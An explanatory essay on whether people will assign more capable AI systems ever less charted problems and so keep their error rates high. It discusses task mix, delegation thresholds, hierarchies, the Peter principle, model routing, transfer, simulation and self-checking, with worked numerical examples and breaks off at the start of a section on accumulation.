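# Why more capable AI may be assigned ever less charted problems

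## What makes a problem charted, and how the mix of tasks sets the error rate

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for tasks ranging from correcting spelling to searching for new mathematics. A system's error rate depends on how well it does each kind of task and on which tasks people give it. A system can therefore improve at every kind of task and still fail as often as before, if its users start giving it harder or stranger work at the same time. People disagree about whether this is likely to happen as AI improves. The disagreement concerns honest mistakes, where a system tries to do what its user asked and gets it wrong, not systems that pursue their own goals.

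### Difficulty, novelty and checkability

"Harder work" can mean work that is more difficult, more novel or less checkable. Difficulty is how much skill or time a task needs. Researchers often express it through a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability. Novelty is how much a task differs from past cases. Checkability is how quickly and reliably a mistake shows up.

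A problem's difficulty doesn't determine how quickly its answer can be checked. Fermat's Last Theorem stood open for more than three and a half centuries, yet when Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a referee found a gap in it within months. By contrast, a competent drafter might write a government's first law on a technology less than five years old in an afternoon, but nobody will know for years whether it was a good law. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) went further and held that policies on social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". Two of its reasons, which the Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* reproduces, are that a policy's consequences keep unfolding with no natural end point, and that each attempt is a one-off with no chance to learn by trial and error.

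Difficulty and novelty can also be measured separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scoring guides for test questions and applies them to 16,108 items. Most of the guides cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, or fields of knowledge. One covers atypicality, because a system may get a question right only because its training data included something similar, and a tester who ignores this will overrate its reasoning. Another covers volume. An exercise of ten simple additions, all of which must be right, is harder than a single addition, even though the arithmetic is no more demanding. A system that gets each sum right 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right about 82% of the time.

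Problems also vary in how easily their answers can be checked. Anyone can check a filled Sudoku grid in a minute or two, however long it took to fill. For other tasks, such as factual recall, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it, according to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers of solutions. Checking can even take more effort than doing the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. Some mistakes also surface late. One example of "shaky verification" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

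*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks that have one right answer once somebody supplies the missing context from tasks that remain uncertain even then. When an answer is hard to check, better information solves the problem only for the first kind of task.

A charted problem has relevant past cases, a known method and feedback that shows soon and reliably whether an answer was right. An uncharted problem lacks most of these, whatever its length or technical difficulty. Famous open conjectures in mathematics fall between the two, because nobody knows how to prove them but a proposed proof can be checked. Hard but checkable tasks therefore deserve their own class.

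Whether a problem counts as charted can also change. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, a programming exercise becomes quick to mark once somebody has written the test cases.

### Why skill needs regular surroundings and feedback

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose quick judgments were good, such as fire commanders who usually considered a single plan and needed no other, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how often intuitive judgment fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to offer stable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid,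 clear feedback.

Either condition can fail without the other. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting found that highly educated, experienced experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, since large historical developments are too complex to forecast and experience could therefore teach the experts little. Their other example is a crew fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding has unexpected damage. Fire and steel behave regularly enough, but the crew had never had a chance to learn how they behave in that situation.

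This difference matters for AI because more capability, or a good simulator, might make up for practice that nobody has had, but neither can discover a regularity that does not exist. Where regularities are weak but real, algorithms can do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which simple algorithms beat human judges in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. The algorithms' forecasts were still often wrong, though less often than the judges', so a system can outperform people on a task and still fail at it much of the time.

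Skill also varies within a single job. Auditors may be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and regard it as the norm. A good record on one part of a job is therefore weak evidence of skill at a related part.

Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or absent and experience can therefore mislead. (Rittel and Webber used "wicked" differently, for problems without definitive answers.) Hogarth's standard example is an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid. The predictions kept coming true because the physician was spreading the disease with unwashed hands.

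*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) recasts the distinction as whether the setting where someone learns matches the setting where they apply the lesson. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores, for example, never sees how low scorers would have performed, and so has no basis for predicting it. Hiring another thousand high scorers will not help, because the hiring rule always excludes low scorers. Novelty in this sense is a mismatch between the two settings, and more data from the learning setting may do nothing to reduce it.

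Applying Kahneman and Klein's work to AI is partly an analogy, because they were writing about fast human intuition, and an AI system that reasons at length or runs experiments can do more than recognise patterns. The analogy is closest in training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), says that a system can practise a task well when it can start fresh attempts, make many of them and be rewarded for good ones. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If that is roughly right, ordinary training will improve AI fastest on charted problems and on hard problems whose solutions are easy to check, and progress on uncharted problems will depend on how far skill transfers from these.

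### The arithmetic of the task mix

Call the shares of different kinds of task in a system's work its task mix. The overall error rate is then a weighted average:

**overall error rate = sum over task classes of (share of the class) × (error rate in the class)**

This invented example compares an old system with a better successor. Each contribution is the share of tasks times the error rate, in percentage points.

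| Task class | Old share | Old error rate | Old contribution | New share | New error rate | New contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 80% | 5% | 4.0 | 50% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Hard but checkable | 18% | 30% | 5.4 | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Uncharted | 2% | 80% | 1.6 | 15% | 50% | 7.5 |
| All tasks | 100% | | **11.0** | 100% | | **11.5** |

The new system has a lower error rate in every row, and on routine work its rate is a fifth of the old system's, but its overall error rate is half a point higher. On the old mix of tasks, it would have erred 3.6% of the time. Improvement therefore lowered the overall error rate by 7.4 points, and the change of tasks raised it by 7.9. The assignment effect is the change in a system's overall error rate that comes from giving it different tasks, which here is the 7.9-point increase.

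How much of the change is attributed to assignment and how much to improvement depends on which step comes first. If the old system gets the new mix first, it errs 25.0% of the time, so assignment adds 14.0 points and improvement then removes 13.5. The net increase is still half a point, but anyone who quotes the size of an assignment effect has to say which system's error rates were used to calculate it.

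The example is also sensitive to the share of uncharted tasks. If they made up 10% of the new mix instead of 15%, with routine tasks filling the difference, the overall error rate would be about 9%, well below the old one. Changing the mix can raise the error rate only so far, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. Once the new system errs on fewer than 11% of tasks in every class, including uncharted ones, no mix of those classes can bring back the old rate.

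Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. An association that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data, in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall but higher in China within every age group. This reversal could not have occurred if patients in both countries had had the same spread of ages. For the same reason, a benchmark can measure improvement but not an assignment effect, because every system answers the same fixed set of questions.

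In software, too, success rates vary with the type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes from five AI agents but only 66.1% of new features. New features' share of one agent's work, Devin's, rose by 9.8 percentage points, yet its acceptance rate climbed from roughly 60% to 80% over 32 weeks. The paper concludes that this climb may understate the real gain. At the average acceptance rates, though, a shift of that size would lower acceptance by less than two percentage points, even if features had replaced the easiest kind of work. Improvement, or whatever else raised acceptance, far outweighed the effect of the harder mix. New features are mostly charted work, and acceptance is only a rough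 measure of correctness, so the case shows only that a harder mix of tasks doesn't always lower the overall success rate.

The choice of classes also matters. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, found that maintainers merged 53.8% of AI pull requests that credited a human co-author and 79.8% of those that did not. The gap arose because the two groups contained different mixes of agents. For Devin alone, the merge rate was 33.5 points higher for requests with a credited co-author, and comparing requests within the same repository shrank that difference to 1.6 points. An "uncharted" class could mislead in the same way. If people give the new system stranger tasks in that class than they gave the old one, its error rate there may stay flat even though it would do far better on the old tasks.

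### Error rates, error counts and harm

An error rate is a proportion, so the number of errors also depends on the number of tasks. If the old system in the example did 1,000 tasks and the new one does 10,000, errors rise from 110 to 1,150, and nearly all of that increase comes from the extra tasks.

Harm also depends on which tasks the errors occur in. An overall error rate doesn't reflect this, because a misspelt heading and a failed epidemic plan each count as one error. Uncharted tasks account for about 15% of the old system's errors and 65% of the new one's. If a mistake on an uncharted task does ten times the damage of any other because it goes unnoticed for longer, damage per hundred tasks roughly triples, from 25.4 units to 79, while the error rate barely changes. The weight of ten is arbitrary, and routine errors can also do severe harm, since a slip in a drug dose can kill someone.

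Handing those uncharted tasks to a system can raise its own error rate and still reduce the total number of mistakes, if whoever would otherwise have done the work would have got more of them wrong. For example, human experts might have got 70% of the tasks wrong, while the system gets 50% wrong.

### Where the two positions part

One position is that people will keep giving more capable systems less charted problems, so the share of tasks these systems get wrong may not fall, however much they improve. The opposing position is that as systems improve, uncharted problems become charted faster than people assign new ones, so errors become rare.

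Juggins, who wrote the essay *superintelligent ai will make mistakes*, uses the term "incompetence gap" for the distance between what an AI attempts and what it can do reliably. In the discussion under the essay, Juggins argues that no existing knowledge will help a system that tries to do something radically new. One commenter replies that mistakes will almost completely disappear above some extreme level of intelligence, because a system at that level could fit simulations to the data it has and learn from the simulations.

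Much of the disagreement is about quantities in the formula. People disagree about whether the uncharted share of AI work grows as systems improve, and how quickly. They also disagree about whether error rates on uncharted tasks fall as fast as those on charted ones, or more slowly because training has so little feedback to work with. Some problems, like the skyscraper fire, are uncharted only because of a lack of practice, and reasoning or simulation might make up for it. It is unclear how many are instead like long-term political forecasting, where there may be no regularities to learn. It also matters whether a system or its user can recognise an uncharted problem before acting on the answer, since declining a task or sending it to someone else changes the mix too.

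## The case that harder problems follow capability

In the January 2025 essay that introduced the incompetence gap, Juggins argues that even a superintelligent AI, one far more able than any human, would keep making mistakes. Juggins reasons that people can learn facts from a book but have to learn skills by trying, failing and adjusting. A commenter on the essay objects that books and schools exist to spare people failures that others have already been through. Juggins agrees that reading reduces the number of failures a learner needs, but replies that most theoretical knowledge comes from attempts that someone later wrote down. Nobody has yet made those attempts on a radically new task, so the system has to make them itself.

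Juggins adds that any particular task stops being hard for a system as it improves, but there is always a harder one. These two claims alone don't imply that the system will make mistakes, because it fails at the edge of its ability only if somebody gives it problems that hard. Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for about two decades, and people still use them only for chess.

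Much therefore depends on Juggins's remaining claim, that people will use AI beyond the range in which it is reliable. They will do so partly because taking risks brings power, and those who wait for reliability lose ground to those who don't. They will also forget that the system is fallible. A commenter similarly predicts that each year without a deliberate attack by AI will make people less careful, and Juggins agrees. Fallibility is easy to forget because a fallible system can still succeed many times in a row. One that fails on one task in a hundred has a 61% chance of getting fifty in a row right. A user who sees this learns something about tasks like those fifty but very little about stranger ones.

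The incompetence gap can therefore stay open however able the system becomes. Suppose a system reliably does work that takes a skilled person an hour, and people give it tasks of up to a day. Its successor reliably does a day's work, and people give it tasks of up to a month. Competence has grown about eightfold, and the gap is wider than before. But Juggins doesn't measure the gap, and the argument doesn't establish how much work falls inside it. If only one task in a thousand does, the system will keep making mistakes, but its error rate will be tiny. The argument bears on error rates only if there is a reason to expect work inside the gap to make up a substantial share of the total.

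*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study of how AI errors change as models grow and tasks get harder, starts from a similar premise about people. It assumes, without testing, that they entrust AI with more general and consequential tasks as it becomes more capable. Its examples of consequential work that AI already does include writing critical software and setting bail amounts. Courts have set bail many times, so that job has plenty of past cases. Work can become more consequential without becoming less charted, so this premise is weaker than the one Juggins needs.

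### When a poor chance of success is good enough

A better reason to expect people to give AI uncharted work is that the alternatives are also worse on such tasks, so a sensible person will accept much lower odds of success than on charted ones.

Suppose that success on a task is worth V to the person deciding, and failure costs L. The best alternative to using the AI, which may be a human expert, another tool or doing nothing, is worth A. If the AI succeeds with probability p, delegating the task is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. Delegation pays when this exceeds A, which rearranges to:

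**p > (A + L) / (V + L)**

If V is 100 and L is 50, using a human expert who succeeds 90% of the time has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50, or 85, and the threshold is 90%. The table keeps V and L fixed and changes only the alternative.

| Best alternative to the AI | A | Success rate the AI must exceed | Failure rate the user can accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human expert who succeeds 90% of the time | 85 | 90% | 10% |
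| A human expert who succeeds 50% of the time | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody else can do the task, and inaction costs nothing | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| Nobody else can do the task, and inaction costs 40 | −40 | 7% | 93% |

When the alternative is an expert with the same gains and losses at stake, the threshold equals the expert's own success rate, whatever V and L are. The threshold is lower if the expert charges more than the AI. For example, a fee 20 units higher reduces A from 85 to 65 and the threshold from 90% to 77%. Human experts, like AI, lack practice and feedback on uncharted problems, so their success rate there is often low, which lowers the threshold for the AI. In an emergency, where waiting is harmful, the threshold can fall almost to zero. If inaction is as bad as failure, any chance of success is worth taking.

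Improving an AI can therefore raise its error rate, because users start to delegate tasks they had held back. Suppose an AI would succeed on 20% of the tasks that nobody else can do but that can safely wait. That is below the 33% threshold for delegating them, so a sensible user leaves them alone and the AI makes no errors on them. If its successor would succeed on 40%, users start to delegate these tasks, and the successor gets 60 of every hundred wrong. Charted work also crosses its threshold as AI improves, but where a good expert is available that threshold is about 90%, so the work adds only about 10 errors per hundred tasks. Further improvement will remove errors of both kinds, so the error rate will eventually fall unless there is a continuing supply of new tasks to delegate.

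Low thresholds also depend on failure doing little damage. If L is 500 instead of 50, an AI needs an 83% chance of success when inaction loses nothing, and 77% when inaction loses 40. A careful user would therefore start by delegating the uncharted tasks where a mistake does limited damage. Checkable tasks are the extreme case, because a user who can recognise a wrong answer and discard it loses little more than computing time. With L at 2 and no alternative, a 2% chance of success is enough. A mathematician might reasonably let an AI fail at a conjecture forty times, since the errors would harm nobody.

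The formula leaves out several things that matter, including harm to people who have no say in the decision. If each failure also causes outsiders a loss of 150, the total loss is 200, and the threshold that takes everyone into account is 67% when inaction causes no loss. A deployer who counts only private losses will go ahead at 33%. Success can also benefit outsiders, which would lower the proper threshold, so the direction of the error depends on the case.

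Another is competition between deployers. Suppose two rival companies can each use an AI that has a 20% chance of success on some task, where success gains 100 and failure loses 50. Using it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50, an average loss of 20. If both companies hold back, neither loses anything, but if only one holds back, it loses 40 in customers or standing. A company that expects its rival to deploy therefore does better by deploying too, since it loses 20 instead of 40. If both deploy, each ends up 20 worse off than if both had waited. This version of Juggins's point about risk and power doesn't require the companies to be reckless, only to fear falling behind. If each trusts the other to wait, neither has a reason to deploy.

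The formula also assumes that p is known. A user can estimate p for a charted task from past attempts, but an uncharted task has few or none, and what people do then matters a good deal.

### Hierarchies and hospitals

Human organisations have long passed their hardest problems to their most capable members. Garicano (2000) gives an economic explanation in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*. It takes time and effort to acquire knowledge and to find out who knows the answer to a given problem. A natural solution is for production workers to learn the most common or easiest problems and pass whatever they can't solve to specialists, who learn the more exceptional ones.

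A hypothetical firm illustrates the effect on error rates. Out of 100 problems, the front line solves 80 and passes 20 to middle managers. They solve 15 and pass 5 to the top specialist, who solves 3. The specialist knows the most but fails on 40% of the problems that reach them, compared with 20% for the front line. The firm leaves 2 of the 100 problems unsolved. If the front line were trained to solve 90, the specialist's problems would probably become even harder, and the firm would do better.

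Hierarchies are therefore good evidence that hard cases go to more capable workers, and they explain why the most capable one can have the worst record. They are not evidence that an organisation's overall error rate stays high. An equally skilled AI that took over only the specialist's job would have the same 40% failure rate, while one that took over every job in the firm would have the firm's 2% rate. Much of the disagreement about AI could arise because some people have the first case in mind and others the second.

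Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that dividing work between levels of lawyer raised output in American law offices by at least 30%, compared with offices where lawyers didn't specialise in this way. It also raised the ratio of 95th-percentile to median earnings from 3.7 to 4.8. They call the effect substantial but not dramatic, and attribute this to the diversity of legal problems and the customised solutions they need. The study measures output and earnings but not mistakes, so it supports only the claim about who gets the hard cases.

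Doctors often refer the sickest patients to the surgeons and hospitals best able to treat them, so an excellent surgeon may lose more patients than a mediocre one. Health authorities adjust for this by estimating, from age, heart function and other illnesses, how many of a surgeon's patients would have died under average care. They divide actual deaths by expected deaths and multiply by the average death rate. If the average death rate in a region is 3%, a surgeon who loses 6% of patients when 8% were expected to die has a risk-adjusted mortality of 2.25%, while a colleague who loses 2% when 1.5% were expected to die has a risk-adjusted mortality of 4%.

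New York State began collecting data on patients' risk factors and deaths in coronary bypass surgery in 1989. Between then and 1992, the death rate predicted from patients' condition rose from about 2.6% to 3.5%, while the actual death rate fell from about 3.5% to 2.8%. Critics pointed out that hospitals had started recording risk factors more thoroughly once they knew the state was scoring them, so the data may overstate how much sicker patients became. That would weaken the evidence that cases became harder, but the fall in the death rate is not in doubt. Surgery thus offers a precedent for harder cases going to more capable people, and the New York figures are evidence against the idea that error rates must then stay high. Bypass surgery is about as well charted as difficult work can be, with thousands of similar operations a year and an outcome that is usually clear within weeks.

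Published death rates can also have the opposite effect. A surgeon who doubts that the adjustment is fair has a reason to turn away the riskiest patients. A company that advertises its AI system's accuracy has a similar reason to steer customers away from uncharted work. Neither Juggins's argument nor the delegation formula accounts for this incentive.

### Promotion on a good record

The Peter principle comes from a satirical 1969 book by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, who proposed that employees tend to rise to their level of incompetence. An organisation keeps promoting people while they do well and stops when they don't, so they end up in jobs they do badly. Juggins's argument closely resembles this one, since in both cases success at one task leads to being given a harder one.

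Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested a version of this on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers between 2005 and 2011. A worker with double a colleague's sales was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month, and being the team's top seller roughly tripled the chance. The economists judged managers by how the same subordinate's sales changed under different bosses. Among those promoted, a manager with double the earlier sales lowered each subordinate's sales by 6.1%. Workers who had shared sales with colleagues tended to become better managers, but firms didn't consistently promote them for it. Benson and colleagues estimate that promoting workers solely for their potential as managers would have raised managerial quality by 30%.

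"Promotions and the Peter Principle" notes that promoting the best salespeople motivates everyone else to sell, so firms may have good reason to accept weaker managers. In line with this, firms put less weight on sales when managers ran large teams, where bad management does more harm. This reason doesn't apply to AI, since a language model won't work harder in the hope of promotion. A company that chose AI systems for unfamiliar work because they did well on routine tasks would suffer from the mismatch without getting this benefit.

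The analogy is weak in one respect, because good sellers made worse managers, while AI systems that do better on one kind of test usually do better on others too. How far that extends to uncharted work is harder to establish. In *The Peter Principle Revisited* (2025), a simulation of promotions, the Peter effect was strongest when firms promoted on merit and the new role required substantially different skills. It was weakest when they promoted by seniority or at random. Extra training after promotion helped particularly where skills transferred poorly. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they fit the idea that a good record is least useful as a guide when the next job differs most from the last.

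In *The Peter Principle*, Lazear (2003) shows that performance would fall after promotion even if firms made no mistakes and the two jobs needed the same ability. Any good record is partly due to luck or temporary circumstances. People who meet a high standard for promotion have, on average, benefited more than most from these, and the benefit doesn't carry over to the next job. Lazear's example is a firm that promotes everybody who tosses three heads in a row. Only one in eight of them will do it again, and the rest will seem to have become worse after promotion. The same would happen if a company tested ten AI systems in a small trial and gave its hardest work to the winner.

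Luck alone can't explain the sales data, because regression to the mean would at most erase the best sellers' advantage, and they did worse than the others. Together, the two studies show that people with the best records are given new and different work, and that they perform worse at it than their records suggested. Neither study measures a workforce's error rate over time, so they don't show whether errors fall across the whole organisation.

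### Improvements that go into harder use

Researchers who study how people work with complex machines have noticed a pattern they call the law of stretched systems. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, says roughly that every system operates at its capacity, and that as soon as something improves, people use the improvement to work at a new intensity and tempo. Hollnagel (2018), who credits the law to Lawrence Hirschhorn, applies it to improvements of any kind, made for any reason.

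The main evidence Woods quotes is a military history of the 1991 Gulf War. Designers meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but commanders used almost every advance to get more work out of the same people, faster and with more complicated procedures. Woods adds that the people doing the work adapt and usually cope, which hides the difficulty from designers. When a failure eventually gets through, reviewers blame human error. If AI follows the same course, its early record in a new role might make it look more capable than it is, because the people around it are quietly catching its mistakes.

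The law is a suggestive but loose precedent for an assignment effect. Doing more of the same work raises the number of errors but not the error rate. Doing it faster may raise the rate, but it doesn't make the problems any less charted. Only the demand for more complex work resembles what Juggins describes. The law also rests on case observations, which don't measure how much of an improvement goes into new demands and how much into fewer failures. The split varies. Airlines now carry many times more passengers through busier skies than they did in the 1970s, yet fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply, partly because the industry has long investigated every crash. Stretching is common, but an industry with good feedback can stretch a system and make it safer at the same time.

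### Routing between models

AI services use a hierarchy similar to Garicano's. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so using the best model for every request is wasteful. Some services use a router, a program that estimates how hard a request is and picks a model accordingly. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Others use a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and the request goes to a stronger one only if the answer fails a check or has a low confidence score.

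Either arrangement can make the best model look bad. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests and its router sends 900 easy ones to the cheap model, which gets 3% wrong. The other 100 go to the strong model, which gets 15% of the easier half wrong and 45% of the harder half, or 30% in all. Then the company upgrades the cheap model so that it handles the easier half of those 100 as well as the strong one does, with no other change in performance. The router now sends the strong model only the 50 hardest requests, so the strong model's error rate rises from 30% to 45%, even though the model hasn't changed and the service makes the same number of mistakes as before.

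Routing is the clearest case of hard problems going to the most capable models, because it is designed to send them there. It can raise the top model's error rate indefinitely. But a router only divides up requests that users have already sent, so it can't make the overall mix harder on its own. Greater capability leads to harder problems across all AI work only if users choose to bring new kinds of problems.

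Routers and cascades also sort requests by how hard they look. A question about an unprecedented situation may be short and ordinary in form. If the cheapest and weakest model gives it a fluent, confident answer, the system doesn't escalate it to the strongest model or to a person, even though it should.

### Would a sensible delegator stop in time?

People may still delegate well even if AI often fails at uncharted work. Under the formula above, a sensible user hands over a task only if the AI's chance of success makes it worthwhile, so the user is better off on average for having tried, however often such tasks fail. The AI might also refuse. Juggins allows that an AI might become reluctant to do some of what people ask if it knew it could do damage it didn't understand.

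Lazear's model adds weight to this objection. A firm that knows its evidence of ability is partly luck sets a higher bar for promotion when fewer than half the candidates suit the harder job, which is the usual case. In one example, a worker belongs in the harder job if true ability is above 2, on a scale where the average is 0. The best policy is to promote only workers whose observed score is above about 4 if luck varies as much as ability, or just above 2 if luck hardly varies. By the same reasoning, a sensible user with poor information about an AI's chances should demand a more impressive record before trusting it with uncharted work.

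The reply is that to raise the bar by the right amount, the user has to know how unreliable the evidence is, which is hardest to find out for uncharted tasks. Suppose a company considers 100 tasks that nobody else can do and that can safely wait, so that the threshold is 33%. The AI would succeed 60% of the time on 20 of them and 20% of the time on the other 80. If the company could tell the two groups apart, it would delegate the 20 and gain 800 units. If it sorts each task correctly only 65% of the time, it will delegate 13 of the good tasks and 28 of the bad ones. It expects a success rate of 60%, gets just under 33%, and loses about 40 units. If it knew how often it misjudged tasks, it would expect a loss and delegate none of them. But it would learn its error rate by checking how its earlier judgments turned out, and for uncharted tasks this feedback arrives late or not at all.

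People who don't know the odds may delegate too much, but they may just as easily be too cautious, and some surely will be. For many tasks, though, it takes only one deployer to go ahead. If five companies independently consider the same unwise project, and each has a 20% chance of overrating its AI enough to try it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Competition makes it worse, because once one company moves, the other four have more to lose by waiting.

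People can also undo a bad assignment, provided they notice it. In *The Peter Principle Revisited*, returning badly performing managers to their old level repaired much of the damage, at least for those whose best work was at that level. Firms seldom do this in practice, which Lazear takes as a sign that most promotions were right. The same inference would be unsafe for an AI working on uncharted problems, because reversals would also be rare if nobody could tell that the work was going wrong.

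## The case that capability extends charted territory

The argument that people will give more capable AI less charted problems assumes that a problem stays uncharted until somebody has tried it and failed. The opposing view is that a capable enough system can do much of the charting itself by transferring methods from similar problems, simulating plans before anyone acts on them, building checks that expose its mistakes, and learning from the records of earlier attempts. If it can do this quickly enough, a problem that is uncharted for people may already be charted for the system that receives it.

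### Transfer

A problem that is new to one profession may be familiar to another. A system transfers skill when it recognises that a new problem has the same structure as ones it has learned from and adapts the known method to fit. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another linked Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, to thicker blood. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. He needed no new experiment to form the hypothesis, only to have read both groups of papers. A system trained on most published medicine has learned from nearly all such groups.

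One commenter on Juggins's essay makes the much broader claim that existing data contain far more know-how than people have extracted. On this view, even without further experiments, the data may already almost fully determine how to do many things that no human has done or even thought of doing. If so, Juggins is wrong that existing knowledge cannot help with something radically new.

Some recent research fits the claim. Harvard (2026) reports that ChatGPT and an in-house OpenAI model helped the physicist Andrew Strominger with a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, after he had stalled on it. The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, describes using GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 to trace alchemical knowledge and decode seventeenth-century letters, and expects such models to produce many advances in history. But Breen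 finds that they do best when experts have already identified the problem, the data are digitised and, above all, a proposed answer can be clearly proven or disproven. Success on such problems, which are hard but checkable, is weak evidence about uncharted ones.

Memory is also easy to mistake for transfer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of a 20-billion-parameter model on episodes from the history of science. The model had to pick which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation of the kind Einstein gave to Lorentz's equations. It chose correctly 87% of the time when the prompt named the episode, but 48% when the prompt disguised it, which is no better than chance. Relativity was the exception, because its formula is recognisable even with different symbols. The model is small by current standards and each condition had only 60 trials, so more capable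 systems might do better.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used invented physics so that models could not simply answer from memory. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read everyday descriptions of events in such a world, inferred its rules, restated them in usable form and predicted what would happen in new situations. They passed in 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in "Decay World", which had unfamiliar laws in four domains. In Decay World the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. Newer models have replaced all three, and 40% is a respectable score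 on laws that differ from real physics. Still, these errors show that transfer can also mislead a system when it applies an old rule where it no longer holds.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such errors at the edge of knowledge. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries among statements that the data distinguish from noise but do not settle as true or false. Plausible falsehoods fall in the same group, and the paper derives a bound on the ratio of discoveries to false claims there. Suppose the data make 100 conjectures look equally good and 30 of them are true. A system that asserts them all makes 30 discoveries and 70 errors, and it can't separate the two without some way to test the conjectures.

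### Simulation

Another commenter predicts that simulation will almost eliminate mistakes at extreme levels of intelligence. An AI system first fits a simulation to real data, then fits a simpler model to the simulation, and uses that model as a low-compute part in a simulation of something larger. Models of atoms reduce the compute needed to simulate molecules, and the same process continues through cells and people to the whole world. The simulation needs surprisingly little data because its parts share parameters. The same few numbers describe a million identical atoms, so the system only has to estimate those few.

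For example, a city might want to know whether a new plan would empty a stadium of 50,000 people in time. Nobody has tried the plan, so there are no past cases. But engineers can measure on ordinary match days how fast people walk, how closely they pack together and how they choose exits. They can then simulate 50,000 spectators who behave the same way and run the plan a thousand times overnight, which gives them something like practice with the untried plan.

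The simulated spectators may not behave like frightened ones, though. The engineers measured the habits in one setting and are applying them in another, which is the mismatch that Hogarth and colleagues warn about. The commenter acknowledges the assumption, saying the method works if the real world has the same shape as the simulation. Errors can also build up along the chain. If each of the four links from atoms to the world independently preserved the result that matters 90% of the time, the whole chain would preserve it only 66% of the time. The commenter also makes an exception for a more intelligent successor, which a system cannot safely simulate because simulating it would mean building it.

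Finding the shared parameters is difficult. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems, all governed by Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. The commenter's argument depends on an AI model finding the one law that all the systems share. The experiment shows that a model can learn from such data without finding that law, though this model was specialised for orbits, so its failure doesn't show that more general models would also fail.

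### Checking

A capable system can also create feedback where none existed. It breaks its answer into separate claims, checks each one by a second method, such as a calculation, a measurement or a computer-checked proof, and revises whatever fails. The physicist Malinowski built a pipeline of this kind and ran it on papers of his own. AI agents try to verify each claim in a paper by reading the background literature, redoing derivations and calculations, or replotting the data. They label each claim verified, partly verified or not verified, and other agents can repeat the process and correct the first agents' work.

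How much this helps depends on how many errors the check catches. Suppose a system gets 30% of its answers wrong, and its check approves 95% of the right answers. If the check catches 80% of the wrong ones, about 8% of the approved answers are wrong. If it catches only a third of them, 23% are. A catch rate of one-third is realistic when a system reviews its own reasoning on unfamiliar material. The models that Zhang tested reported no error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. Checks work best when they use a different method from the original answer, so that they don't repeat its mistake.

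Some feedback takes time even for a highly capable AI system. It can design a better survey of a new law's effects, or find an early sign that seems to predict them, but it can't confirm that the sign is reliable until the later effects appear.

### Accumulation

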